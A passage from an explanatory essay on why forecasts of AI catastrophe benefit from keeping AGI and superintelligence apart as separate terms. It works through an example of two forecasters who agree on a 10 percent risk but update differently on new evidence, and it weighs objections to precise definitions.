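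Koçak and colleagues also checked whether apparently opposed conclusions really conflict, by asking whether one person could hold both. The conclusions conflicted in 82 percent of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 37 percent of the pairs about jobs. One possible reason the other pairs about jobs were compatible is that one speaker meant what AI can do and the other meant what will happen to workers, though speakers may also have been discussing different jobs or periods. However, the method could miss verbal disputes, because about 40 percent of the definitions in these arguments were implicit and the models had to infer them. If two guests meant different things by "AGI" without saying so, a model might record their disagreement about the word as one about the future.

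### Two people who both say 10 percent

Separating the terms can also reveal disagreement where there seemed to be none. Suppose Priya and Jonas both put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent, and both think only a superintelligence could cause one. Priya gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by then and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Jonas gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving by then and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does.

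Now suppose AI companies report unexpectedly fast progress. Priya and Jonas agree that this news is twice as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2050 as if it isn't, and that it has no bearing on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Each of them should then double their odds of arrival by 2050. Priya's odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 percent, and Jonas's go from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33 percent.

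They might instead learn of an experiment suggesting that superintelligence would be hard to control. They would then double their odds of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, but they wouldn't change their odds that it will arrive.

| | Priya's risk | Jonas's risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% | 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% |
| After the news of fast progress only | 0.67 × 0.20 = 13% | 0.33 × 0.50 = 17% |
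| After the control experiment only | 0.50 × 0.33 = 17% | 0.20 × 0.67 = 13% |
| After both | 0.67 × 0.33 = 22% | 0.33 × 0.67 = 22% |
| If superintelligence arrives (no other news) | 20% | 50% |

News of fast progress alarms Jonas more, and the control experiment alarms Priya more. Anyone who knew only that both had said 10 percent would be puzzled by their reactions and might accuse one of them of ignoring the evidence. After both pieces of news, they agree again on the total, but still for different reasons.

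The difference may not affect what they want done today. A policy that halved either the chance of superintelligence or its danger would cut both their risk estimates to 5 percent. But if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, Jonas would think catastrophe was as likely as not, while Priya would think things would probably be fine.

### The case against separating

Keeping the terms apart may seem pedantic to people who expect AGI, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence to arrive within months of one another. Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived rises by 5 percentage points a year around 2030, and the forecaster assumes superintelligence always follows six months later. Their probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is then 2.5 points below their probability of AGI. Forecasts of this kind are far too rough for such a gap to matter.

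That is a good reason for people who share the expectation to use one word among themselves, but not with everyone else, because the short gap is a large part of what the others dispute. The sceptics in the institute's debate gave a 90 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100, but they didn't expect AI to displace humans until 2450. A reader who treated the two as one event would report that the sceptics are nearly certain superintelligence will take over this century, which is close to the opposite of their view.

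Another complaint is that forecasters who can choose among definitions never have to be wrong. When 2027 comes, someone who predicted AGI by that year can pick a loose definition and declare success, while a critic can pick a strict one and declare failure. Having more definitions makes this easier. If a forecaster made ten independent predictions, each with a 20 percent chance of coming true, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one did. Real predictions about AI overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a forecaster could still publicize a prediction that came true and ignore the others.

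Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing the definition before the outcome is known. They can still publish several dates for several milestones, as long as they say beforehand which one they want people to judge them by. Leaving "AGI" undefined doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster can then choose any meaning afterwards.

The hardest objection to answer is that precise terms can fail to capture what matters. A forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues said of limits on AI research, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people worry about. The Metaculus questions have this problem, since the ability to play *Montezuma's Revenge* is not why anyone fears a machine. Toner's defence of vague words also has some force here, because people could usefully discuss a distant technology without agreeing on its exact boundary.

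How precise the terms need to be depends on what people need to decide. Two friends who wonder whether AI will change the world can say "AGI" and lose very little. A government that wants to know whether it has one year or ten between human-level AI and superintelligence has to ask about each separately, even if it can define them only roughly.
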